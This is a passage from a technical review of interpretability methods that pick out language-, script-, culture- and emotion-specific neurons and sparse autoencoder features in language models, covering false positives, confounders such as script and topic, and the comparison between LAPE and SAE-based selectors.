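Shuffling the labels gives a simple estimate of this rate. If 3,000 neurons have an entropy below 0.8 with the real labels and an average of 30 do with shuffled labels, about 1% of the 3,000 are probably false positives.

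The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses p-values instead. It sorts the N p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest rank i for which

p_i ≤ (i / N) × 0.05

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the neurons' p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank at which the p-value is no more than 5% times the rank divided by the number of neurons tested. It then accepts all the results up to that rank, which keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted neurons that are false finds, at or below 5%. With 350,000 neurons, a single accepted neuron would need a p-value of 0.00000014 or less, but if 1,000 neurons are accepted, the last one only needs 0.00014. The guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of correlation between them. It also requires valid p-values, so the procedure can't correct p-values that were calculated by treating clustered tokens as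 independent. It also doesn't show which of the accepted neurons are false finds.

### Separate data for selection and testing

Testing the selected neurons on new texts removes the circularity. In the politeness example, an expected 0.06 false neurons would pass the same test on 40 new prompts. But repeating the test also discards many real neurons. A neuron with true rates of 75% and 25% has only a 15% chance of passing twice. It is usually better to select neurons on one set of texts and measure their effect sizes on another, without applying the strict cutoff again.

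The two sets need to contain different documents, preferably with no near-copies between them. The distribution-aware study selected neurons on a Wikipedia snapshot from November 2023 and tested them on separate text from a June 2023 snapshot. Its second test set, FLORES, gives some protection against results that are specific to Wikipedia.

Test data have sampling error too. On Belebele, the reading test, mean replacement of the single-language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B turned 612 correct answers in the target languages into wrong ones and 301 wrong answers into correct ones, a net loss of 311 out of 6,300. A paired test of these two counts gave a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. This is too low, because the 6,300 items are 900 questions translated into seven languages and aren't independent, but the difference is still large enough to be convincing. Smaller changes call for more caution, since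 a change of 0.4 points in one language on the maths test is a single problem out of 250.

### Bootstrap overlap

Researchers often check whether a selection is stable by repeating it on bootstrap samples, as Cavus and colleagues did for hallucination. If the selected neurons change a lot between samples, the exact list depends heavily on the sample used.

High overlap is less informative. Suppose one of the false politeness neurons fired on 15 of the 20 polite prompts and 5 of the 20 rude ones. In a bootstrap sample, each polite prompt drawn has a 75% chance of being one on which the neuron fired, and each rude prompt has a 25% chance, so the neuron passes the test in 38% of bootstrap samples. A real neuron with the same counts would pass just as often. On new prompts, the false neuron would pass only 0.04% of the time. The bootstrap shows how sensitive a selection is to individual texts,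 but it can't remove a coincidence that is already in the sample.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) combined the bootstrap with separate data and shuffled labels. Zhou looked for neurons related to fear, happiness and sadness in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that processes images and text. Zhou divided photographs from four classes (the three emotions and neutral) into three sets: 211 per class to rank the neurons, 70 per class to choose how many to keep, and 70 per class for the final test. Each neuron's gated product was recorded once per image, on the last token of the prompt, which avoids the problem of correlated tokens.

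Zhou ranked neurons by a consensus of four scores and kept 256 for the concept of fear. Across 50 bootstrap samples, the average Jaccard overlap with the original selection was 0.588, meaning about 74% of the neurons were the same. Of the 256 neurons, 123 were selected in at least 80% of the bootstrap samples. When Zhou compared selections from five separate parts of the data, the overlap fell to 0.203, or about 34% of the neurons, which is still far more than chance would produce. The overlap was probably lower because these samples were smaller and, unlike the bootstrap samples, shared no images.

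Setting the fear neurons to zero lowered the share of fear images that the model recognised by 0.129, or 9 of the 70 test images. Zhou compared this with four kinds of control, each repeated 20 times:

- random neurons
- random neurons from the same layers
- neurons from the same layers with a similar average activation
- neurons selected by repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels

For every kind of control, the effect was above the range covering 95% of results. The p-value in each comparison was (1 + 0)/(1 + 20) ≈ 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 repetitions. Pooling all 80 controls lowered it to 0.012.

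Zhou also divided the loss on fear by the average change in the other three classes and got 27. This high ratio is unreliable evidence that the neurons are highly specific, because the figures imply that the other classes changed by a total of only one image out of 210. If two images had changed, the ratio would have been 13.5. The comparison with the controls is therefore better evidence.

### Real associations without a specific effect

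Ruling out chance shows that a neuron is associated with a label in texts like those in the sample. It doesn't show what the neuron does in the model, and even a stable ranking can select neurons with little causal effect.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured this gap for sparse autoencoder features in two small language models, Pythia 160M and 410M. It used 60% of the text to train the autoencoders, another 20% to assign a concept to each feature and the remaining 20% to test the feature's effect. Each concept was a next token. A feature passed the selection test if its concept was more than four times as common where the feature was active as in the text overall.

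The study tried this test on 16 features that should fail, including random directions, scrambled features and features that were almost never active, and all 16 failed. It then took the 600 real features with the strongest associations and removed each one's contribution while the model ran. A feature counted as supported if removing it harmed predictions of its concept significantly more than other predictions.

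The test text contained too few examples of the concept for 191 of the features, and another four had no suitable control, which left 405. Removing the feature had the expected effect for 45% of these, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly. So the selection test was informative, but a feature that passed it was still slightly more likely to fail the causal test than to pass it.

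The other 55% may still have a causal role, since a feature that fails one causal test may pass another. The study checked its causal test on directions designed to affect a particular token. In Pythia 160M, the test detected 90% of these directions, and it supported 40% of the real features and none of the controls. In Pythia 410M, the designed directions often had the wrong effect, so they couldn't be used to measure the test's sensitivity. When the study instead activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

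## Separating a concept from script, topic and other correlated properties

A larger sample reduces chance differences between labels, but it can't remove real differences unrelated to the concept. For example, every Japanese text in an ordinary corpus is in Japanese script, so a neuron that detects the script looks exactly like one that detects the language, as these two invented neurons show.

| Neuron | English | Japanese in Japanese script | Japanese in Latin script |
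|---|---|---|---|
| U, detects the script | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| V, detects the language | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

English and Japanese Wikipedia provide only the first two columns, where U and V have the same rates. Both neurons therefore have an entropy of zero, and either one would identify Japanese text perfectly. Using a hundred times as much text wouldn't change these scores. Shuffling the labels wouldn't rule out U either, because U really is associated with the label. Even ablation may not distinguish U from V, because if the model uses U to write Japanese characters, disabling it will damage Japanese text but not English text.

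Script is a confounder here, a property that varies with the label. Topic is another, since Japanese and English Wikipedia cover different people and places. Adding Chinese to the comparison would raise the entropy of a neuron for the characters that Chinese and Japanese share, but not of a neuron for kana, which only Japanese uses. A researcher needs text for the third column to tell U from V.

### Converting text to Latin letters

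*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* produced such text by romanisation, or conversion to Latin letters. It used translations of the same sentences in eleven languages, including Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. It ran LAPE separately on the original and romanised texts, in two Llama and two Gemma models, and compared the resulting lists of neurons.

The Jaccard overlap between the two lists was about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. For lists of equal size, this means they shared about 20% and 40% of their neurons. The neurons for romanised text also had almost no overlap with the English list. By contrast, shuffling the words within each sentence left an overlap of about 0.60. The selection therefore depends much more on the written form of words than on their order. But shuffled French still consists of French words, so the shuffling result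 doesn't separate script from language.

Small changes in spelling also had a large effect. When some languages were romanised both with and without accents, the two versions shared only slightly more neurons with each other than with the original. Both versions are in Latin script, so these neurons may respond to particular letter sequences or tokens rather than to the script as a whole.

Romanised text may also be unfamiliar to the model. To check this, the researchers had the models translate it into English and scored the translations by their similarity to a reference. In Llama 3 8B, romanising the input lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.67 for Russian, from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese. The researchers argue that the models understand romanised text, so unfamiliarity can't explain the low overlap. This argument is convincing for Russian but not for Japanese,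 Korean or Urdu, where the scores were below 0.2.

The comparison is also weak because LAPE scores depend on which languages are compared, and the second selection apparently used romanised text for all of them. A neuron could respond equally to Hindi in both scripts and still drop off the Hindi list because it also fires on romanised Marathi. The English results suggest that this happened. English text hardly changes when romanised, yet some neurons were on the English list only in the original run, presumably because the other languages' text had changed. A cleaner test would score romanised Hindi against the other languages in their usual scripts.

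### What ablating the script-dependent neurons did

The researchers then divided the English and Hindi neurons into those only on the original list and those on both lists. They replaced each English neuron's activation with its average on Hindi text, and each Hindi neuron's activation with its average on English text. The table shows perplexity after the replacement divided by perplexity before it, so 1 means no change.

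| Model | Text | Original list only | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | English | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hindi | 7.74 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | English | 5.21 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Hindi | 0.68 | 2.23 |

In the Llama models, random neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.00, so only the neurons on the original list clearly have an effect, but the direction of that effect is inconsistent. Replacing the Hindi neurons cut perplexity by two thirds in one Llama model and raised it almost eightfold in the other. The researchers attribute the fall to the smaller model often switching to English, which is easier for it to predict. Switching to English would lower perplexity on the model's own continuation, but not on a fixed Hindi text.

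The perplexities also look wrong. The reported ratios and absolute changes imply that the unmodified 1B model had a perplexity of about 2,400 on English, far above normal for such a model.

The paper's main text concludes from these experiments that the model needs the neurons unaffected by changes of script or word order for generation, but its appendix concludes that neurons tied to script matter most. The romanisation results for Llama fit the appendix better, but in Gemma the neurons that appeared on both lists had the larger effect on Hindi.

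In the examples of generated text, zeroing the Hindi neurons that LAPE found with both normal and shuffled word order made Llama 3.2 1B mix Devanagari and Latin letters within single words. Zeroing random neurons didn't cause this. Some LAPE neurons therefore seem to help the model stay in one script.

### A language with two scripts

Serbian is a better test because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a simple rule converts one to the other. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compares the sparse autoencoder features active at the end of a sentence in each script. In Gemma 3 models, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The same-sentence overlap rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

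That study used only 30 sets of sentences. A larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), used 300 sentences and added Russian, a different language from Serbian that shares a script with it. The overlaps below are averages over all layers of Gemma 3 27B.

| Texts compared | What they share | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | language, wording, meaning | 0.73 |
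| English sentence and English paraphrase | language, script, meaning | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | script, meaning | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | meaning | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | none of these | 0.13 |

Changing the script made less difference than changing the wording or the language. This seems to contradict the romanisation study, but Karne counted all active features, most of which probably concern the content of the sentence, whereas LAPE keeps only the few units that distinguish languages best. A model could represent the content of a sentence similarly in both scripts while its most language-selective neurons depend on script. Running LAPE on Serbian in each script, with the other languages unchanged, would test this.

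Karne took features that responded to the same content in English and Russian and checked whether they also responded to it in Serbian, which is natively written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. In a late layer, they failed to respond in 25.6% of cases when the text was in Latin letters and 34.6% when it was in Cyrillic. Karne suggests that the models were trained on less Serbian text in Cyrillic. Neurons selected for a concept in one script may therefore respond less reliably in another.

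### Subtracting language neurons from culture neurons

Culture is even harder to isolate than language, because texts from a culture are usually in its language. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) tried to separate culture from language by subtraction. They assembled 69 datasets of proverbs, survey answers, stories, social norms and other material from six cultures, whose languages are English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They calculated culture activation probability entropy (CAPE), which is the LAPE formula with cultures in place of languages, and kept the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons.

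The German culture texts include sentences such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("family is important in my life"), so a neuron for the German language would also get a low CAPE score. To remove such neurons, Namazifard and Galke ran LAPE on Wikipedia and subtracted each language's neurons from those of the corresponding culture. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, which they called "pure" culture neurons.

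Subtraction removes a neuron only if the neuron passes the cutoffs of both selections. Suppose the activity threshold is 0.55, and a neuron fires on 54% of tokens in German Wikipedia, 56% in the German culture texts and almost none in other languages. LAPE excludes it and CAPE includes it, so a difference of two percentage points makes it a pure culture neuron. The 1% cut can also separate two nearly identical scores. A looser LAPE selection would leave fewer pure culture neurons and a stricter one would leave more, so the figure of 56.7% partly depends on the choice of cutoffs.

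Some neurons would remain after subtraction even if both selections used similar text. Subtracting one of Zhang and colleagues' two selections on maths problems from the other would have left about a fifth of the language-specific neurons. Here the culture texts also differ from Wikipedia in style and subject. A neuron that responds to informal German might fire often on the culture texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and subtraction would keep it. Subtraction can also remove too much, because it drops any neuron that responds to both the German language and German culture.

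A useful control would be to run the same procedure on two collections of German text that differ in style but not in cultural content, such as news and technical manuals. If half of the neurons also remained after that subtraction, the 56.7% figure wouldn't be evidence of culture neurons.

The ablation results don't resolve the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the pure culture neurons raised perplexity about 76.3% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons. The effect was mostly limited to the target culture, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But Namazifard and Galke measured perplexity on the culture texts, which were apparently written in each culture's own language, so zeroing leftover language neurons would produce the same pattern. They could also have zeroed the pure German culture neurons and measured perplexity on German Wikipedia. If it rose as much there, the neurons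 would be specific to German rather than to German culture.

Namazifard and Galke also found no pure culture neurons common to all six cultures, and concluded that cultural representations are highly specific. However, CAPE almost guarantees this result because, like LAPE, it excludes neurons that fire often on every label.

### Holding the language constant

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) avoids confusing culture with language by selecting neurons with English questions only. The questions are multiple-choice and cover everyday life in 16 countries. The paper scores neurons by gradient times activation rather than by firing rate, because cultural content may occupy only a few tokens of a text.

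They removed two other confounders. They subtracted each neuron's score on a control set that kept the answer options but not the question, to exclude neurons that only help with the multiple-choice format. To exclude neurons that only respond to country names, they wrote short passages in which the answer is a country the passage mentions, and removed the neurons that scored highest on these.

Less than 1% of neurons remained, including some in the attention layers. Suppressing them lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30% but hardly changed scores on general language tests. Yamamoto and colleagues selected the neurons using questions about food, work and sport, but suppressing them also lowered scores on questions about education, family and holidays, so the neurons are not tied to a single topic. The neurons for a particular country also affected knowledge of related cultures.

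Most of the neurons were in the early and middle layers, whereas Namazifard and Galke found theirs mainly in the upper layers. LAPE also finds most language neurons in the upper layers of multilingual models, which fits the suspicion that many CAPE neurons concern language. But the two studies also used different scores and tasks, which could explain the difference.

### Programming languages

Programming languages differ in purpose as well as syntax. A neuron that fires mainly on PHP, which is used mostly for websites, might respond to web addresses and page layouts instead of PHP syntax. Kargaran and colleagues selected neurons using ordinary GitHub code files, which don't control for purpose. Their English texts came from Wikipedia, so the "English" neurons might respond to prose in general and fire just as often on a German article.

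For a different analysis, Kargaran and colleagues also collected 581 code snippets, each in seven programming languages. The seven versions come from solutions to the same problem and share their structure and variable names. These snippets could show whether a neuron selected on GitHub files still prefers its language when the task is the same.

C# is hard to separate from Java, a problem similar to the overlap between Chinese and Japanese. C# was the language most similar to the others in the models' internal representations, and it shares much of its syntax with Java. Kargaran and colleagues found that neurons selected for only one programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31, just before the output. This suggests that these neurons help choose the symbols of a particular language, which would again tie them to its written form.

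### Grammatical categories in a Persian model

Parallel texts remove differences in topic but not in script. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati, 2026) uses translations of the same 1,000 sentences in eight languages as input to ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian. It applies LAPE to the 768 coordinates of each layer's output, not to hidden units.

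LAPE assigned by far the most units to Japanese, a few to Arabic, Hindi and Russian, and none to English, French, German or Turkish. The last four are the only languages in the study that use Latin letters, so no language that shared its script with another got any units. Basirat and colleagues suggest that Japanese stands out because its script has so little in common with Persian, and because the model splits text into tokens based on Persian words.

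They also used grammatical categories as labels, and most of the gender units were assigned to neuter. They attribute this to the variety of neuter nouns. But among the languages in the study, only German and Russian have a full neuter class, whereas masculine and feminine words also come from Arabic, French and Hindi. A unit that detects Russian could therefore look like a neuter unit. Suppose it fires on 60% of Russian tokens and 5% of all others, and that half of the neuter words but only a fifth of the masculine ones are Russian. It then fires on 32.5% of neuter words and 16% of masculine ones, although it ignores gender. The instrumental case, which got the most units of any case, has the same problem because it exists in Russian but not in English, French or German.

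Unequal label frequencies can add to the problem, because firing rates measured on few tokens are less precise. Basirat and colleagues assigned each unit to the label for which its activation rate was highest, so rare labels can gain units by chance. They don't report how many tokens each label had. Using the same number of tokens per label would remove this difference in precision. Comparing neuter with masculine words within German, and separately within Russian, would remove the effect of language.

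### Designs that separate correlated labels

Each way of matching texts holds some properties constant and leaves others free to vary.

| Design | Example | Held constant | Can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched topics | football articles in two languages | broad topic | details, style, script |
| Parallel texts | a news story and its translation | meaning, topic | script, tokens, translated style |
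| Transliteration | Russian in Cyrillic and Latin letters | language, wording, meaning | script, tokens, familiarity |
| Two native scripts | Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters | language, wording, meaning | script, tokens, some familiarity |
| Minimal pairs | "the cat slept" and "the cats slept" | everything except one feature | the particular words that change |

Minimal pairs provide the tightest control, but a neuron might respond only to the word that changes. Researchers therefore need many pairs in which different words change, and should test the neurons on words they didn't use for selection.

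Another option is to cross the labels by collecting texts for every combination of them. Suppose a researcher wants to find neurons for Japanese culture. An ordinary corpus has texts about Japan in Japanese and texts about Egypt in Arabic. A crossed design adds texts about Japan in Arabic and texts about Egypt in Japanese. The table shows three more invented neurons.

| Neuron | Japan, in Japanese | Egypt, in Arabic | Japan, in Arabic | Egypt, in Japanese |
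|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| X | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The ordinary corpus provides only the first two columns, where the neurons have identical values. The other two columns show that W responds to the Japanese language, X to Japan as a subject, and Y only to Japanese text about Japan. The researcher measures the effect of culture by comparing text about Japan with text about Egypt within each language. The difference is zero in both languages for W and 0.55 in both for X. For Y it is 0.55 in Japanese and zero in Arabic, so an average over the two languages would wrongly suggest a moderate effect in both.

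Researchers can cross ablation tests in the same way. If disabling X harms answers about Japan in both Japanese and Arabic but doesn't harm answers about Egypt, the damage depends on the subject, not the language. The crossed texts may still differ in other ways, since a model's training data probably contains less about Japan in Arabic than in Japanese.

The same reasoning applies to hallucination. In Gao and colleagues' data, the hallucinated and correct answers came from different questions, and the wrong answers probably concerned more obscure subjects, so their classifier might partly detect obscurity. Comparing correct and wrong answers to the same question would hold the subject constant, but would restrict the study to questions on which the model's answers vary.

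## Applying the same scores to learned features instead of neurons

Well-matched texts rule out properties that vary with the label, but a neuron may also respond to something that none of the texts contain. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens, on almost none in six other languages, and on 60% of tokens in knitting patterns. If the sample has no knitting patterns, the neuron gets a low LAPE score and ablation tests on the seven languages show damage only to French, so neither result reveals that the neuron also responds to knitting patterns.

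A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts if the first alone means French, the second alone means knitting, and both together mean chess. Each neuron then responds to two concepts, but their activations together still show which concept is present, as long as the concepts rarely occur together. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible cause. It also cites a study by Geva and colleagues (2020), in which neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

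### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate concepts. It is a small network that reads a vector x of activations from the model, turns it into a longer list z of feature values, and uses these to reconstruct x:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to bring the reconstruction close to x, while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Some SAEs limit the number of active features with an L1 penalty, like the one in sparse probes. Others, called TopK SAEs, keep the k highest values for each token and set the rest to zero. When a feature is active, it adds its own column of W_dec to the reconstruction, much as a neuron adds its writing vector to the residual stream. Training uses no labels, so researchers still need a selector to find the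 features for French.

Andrylie and colleagues used existing TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, one for each of its 16 layers. Each SAE takes a feed-forward layer's output of 2,048 numbers and represents it with at most 32 active features out of 131,072.

### SAE-LAPE step by step

SAE-LAPE starts with 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each of 15 languages. It counts a feature as firing on a token if its value is above zero after the autoencoder keeps only the 32 highest values. A feature with a positive value therefore counts as off if 32 others have higher values, whereas whether a neuron counts as firing doesn't depend on other neurons. The method then computes firing rates and their entropy exactly as LAPE does.

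With at most 32 of 131,072 features active per token, the average firing rate can't exceed about 0.02%, which is why Andrylie and colleagues replaced LAPE's activity filter. Their filter requires a feature to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language, which is very strict for such sparse units. Since the firing rates in a layer add up to at most 32, no more than 320 features per layer can reach 10% in any one language. The features that pass also fire thousands of times, too often for low entropy to arise by chance from rare firing.

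The second requirement mainly removes features whose firings cluster in texts on one topic. The examples average about 40 tokens, so a feature that fired on each token independently with 10% probability would appear in 98.5% of the examples. A feature that fires evenly throughout a language therefore tends to meet both requirements or neither.

Finally, SAE-LAPE keeps a feature if its firing rate in every other language is less than half its rate in the top language. Although the method is named after an entropy score, it sets no entropy cutoff, so this last rule decides which features count as specific. A feature that fires on 60% of French tokens and on 29% of tokens in each of the other 14 languages would qualify as French, although its entropy is 2.68 and the maximum is 2.71. LAPE would rank a neuron with those rates among the least specific.

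The method found 540 single-language features among about two million, or 36 per language on average. Most were in the middle and late layers, where LAPE's neurons for this model also cluster. Another 503 features were shared between languages. Features shared by two to eight languages had a similar distribution across layers, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers. This fits Tang and colleagues' idea that models convert text into a shared form and back.

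Andrylie and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe what each feature responds to, based on the 40 examples that activated it most. A language model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on new examples. Median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, GPT-4.1 described one English feature as responding to conversation and another as responding to formal writing.

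Some of the descriptions are too narrow. Two Korean features are described as being about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but to pass the filter they must fire on more than a tenth of Korean tokens and in nearly every Korean example. Text about the king may produce their strongest activations, but it can't explain most of them. One "Turkish" feature also responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words, so replacing neurons with SAE features evidently doesn't guarantee one meaning per unit.

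### Features compared with LAPE neurons

Andrylie and colleagues tested the features by adding a fixed vector to the layer's output at every token. To suppress a feature, they subtracted its decoder column, scaled by 0.2 times the feature's highest value. Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly on that language. Activating them had little effect on that language but could badly disrupt the others. English was an exception, which they attribute to the SAEs splitting English into finer features that fire too rarely to pass the filter.

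The subtraction happens whether or not the feature was active, so this isn't ablation in the usual sense. The pattern fits what we would expect if the features raise the probability of a language's words, since making French words less likely harms predictions of French and making them more likely harms predictions of all other text. As with LAPE neurons, this is better evidence that the features control the output language than that they make the model competent in it. When the model generated text without a prompt, activating the features often switched it to the chosen language, although stronger settings made more of the text incoherent.

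Suppressing LAPE neurons in the same way had weaker and less isolated effects. Andrylie and colleagues take this as evidence that features have more specific meanings, but the comparison favoured the features in two ways. SAE-LAPE keeps only single-language units, whereas LAPE also keeps neurons that several languages share, so some of the off-target damage may come from the selection rule. The experiment also moved each neuron by its highest gate activation and ignored the second branch. If that branch is usually negative on French text, the neuron normally subtracts its writing vector, and the experiment pushed it in the wrong direction.

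The selected units also served as a simple language classifier, which counts how often each language's units fire in a text and chooses the language with the highest count. On 15 languages, the features in Llama 3.2 1B scored slightly below fastText, a dedicated text classifier, while LAPE neurons did poorly. But in two Gemma 2 models, features and neurons performed similarly. The counting rule favours languages with more selected units, a problem that Andrylie and colleagues acknowledge for features. It may be worse for neurons because the number LAPE selects varies widely between languages.

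### Scoring features by differences in activation

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, also select SAE features for each language, but they use the size of the activations:

score = average activation on the target language − average activation on the other languages

They apply this to the residual stream and take the highest-scoring features in each layer. According to Andrylie and colleagues, ablating these features at selected layers substantially raised the model's loss on the target language and left other languages largely unaffected. The three invented features below show how the two selectors can disagree.

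| Feature | Firing rate: French | Firing rate: others | Average value when active: French | Average value when active: others | Difference in averages | SAE-LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | keeps |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 1.20 | rejects |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 | 8 | none | 0.32 | rejects |

The difference in averages ranks feature 2 first because its activations are large, even though it is active on every language. It also ranks the rare but exclusive feature 3 above feature 1. SAE-LAPE keeps only feature 1. Replacing the difference in averages with the standardised mean difference would reduce the advantage of features with large activations.

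SAE-LAPE's counts can also show which layers language features are concentrated in. The other method can't, because it takes a fixed number of features from every layer. Andrylie and colleagues didn't run the two scores on the same SAE, so it isn't clear which selects features with more specific effects. Neither score separates a language from its script, and LAPE doesn't either.

### The case for going back to neurons

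In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether neurons mix unrelated concepts as much as the use of SAEs assumes. Arora and colleagues had already reported in January that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, including a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

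Cammarata examined "neuron poles" in language models, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and he attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He warns that the number depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job.

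A neuron can have a single job without being specific to one language. Cammarata mentions the choice of whether to group closely related idioms in two languages, and a neuron that groups them could have one clear meaning but fire equally on both languages. His estimate therefore doesn't show that 90% of poles would make good units for a language selector. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University doubts the broader claim and considers the essay little more than a hunch.

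*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6 35B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised loss by only 2.9%. A neuron had most of its influence when its activation was above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

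However, a small share of neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A short list of French neurons may therefore include only a small part of the neurons the model uses on a French sentence.

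*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the name "John". A selector that compared texts on computing and religion would find no preference, because the neuron's function is related to neither label.

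This result is narrower than showing that each neuron responds to one concept. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several tests of whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays one causal role. The "John" neuron seems to play one causal role without firing on a coherent set of inputs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds that whether a unit looks polysemantic depends on which concepts people have names for.

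Superposition may also affect some parts of a model more than others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not among feed-forward neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, SAEs would be more useful for the residual stream, which Deng and colleagues studied, than for choosing between neurons.

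Neurons can be useful without an SAE or labelled training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by reading the passages that activated them most and the words they promoted. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods.

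### Scoring positive and negative activations separately

The "John" neuron promotes the name by subtracting its writing vector. When its gate is open, its second branch is negative, so the product is negative. A selector based on the gate activation counts the neuron as firing, but one that requires a positive product misses it. Another neuron might use both directions, as in this invented example.

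| What counts as firing | French | Japanese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate activation above zero | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Strongly positive product | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Strongly negative product | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The gate activation doesn't differ between the languages, but the neuron pushes the model in opposite directions on them. Scoring each pole separately would find one unit for French and another for Japanese. Zeroing the whole neuron would remove both functions, so a more precise test of the French one would zero only the positive products.

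In the distribution-aware study, LAPE lost most of its selectivity when it used the product, but that test counted every value above zero as firing. Counting only extreme values on each side might work better if, as Tigges and colleagues found, weak values matter little. The activity filter would also have to change. With equal samples from seven languages, a neuron can exceed its own 97th percentile on at most 21% of the tokens in any one language, so a rule that requires firing on half of the tokens would exclude every neuron.

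## How the choice of selector changes which neurons are found

Two selectors applied to the same model and texts often produce lists with few neurons in common. The two scores may measure different properties of a neuron, or small samples may make both lists unreliable. The model may also hold the same information in many neurons, so that different lists are equally good. Or the selectors may rank the neurons similarly, but one keeps many more. More data would help only if small samples are the cause.

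### Early comparisons in BERT-type models

Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of the 768 coordinates in a layer of multilingual BERT. One used the difference between class averages, one used the weights of a linear classifier, and one used a Gaussian classifier, which models activations as bell curves and adds the most useful coordinate at each step. For every combination of language, grammatical attribute and layer, the top 100 coordinates from all three rankings had more in common than the roughly 1.7 expected by chance.

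They also found a flaw in the usual test, which trains a classifier on the top-ranked units and treats its accuracy as a measure of the ranking. The accuracy can be high because the classifier is good, even if the ranking is poor. In some cases, the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with randomly ordered units than the linear classifier was with the top units from its own ranking.

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods on BERT and two related models. The table shows the results for parts of speech in BERT. The second column is the accuracy of a classifier trained on 30 selected coordinates, and the third is each method's average Jaccard overlap with the others.

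| Method | Accuracy with 30 coordinates | Overlap with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 92% | 0.27 |
| Elastic net | not tested | 0.26 |
| Classifier with L1 penalty | 93% | 0.24 |
| Classifier with L2 penalty | 95% | 0.18 |
| High activation coincides with the concept | 91% | 0.16 |
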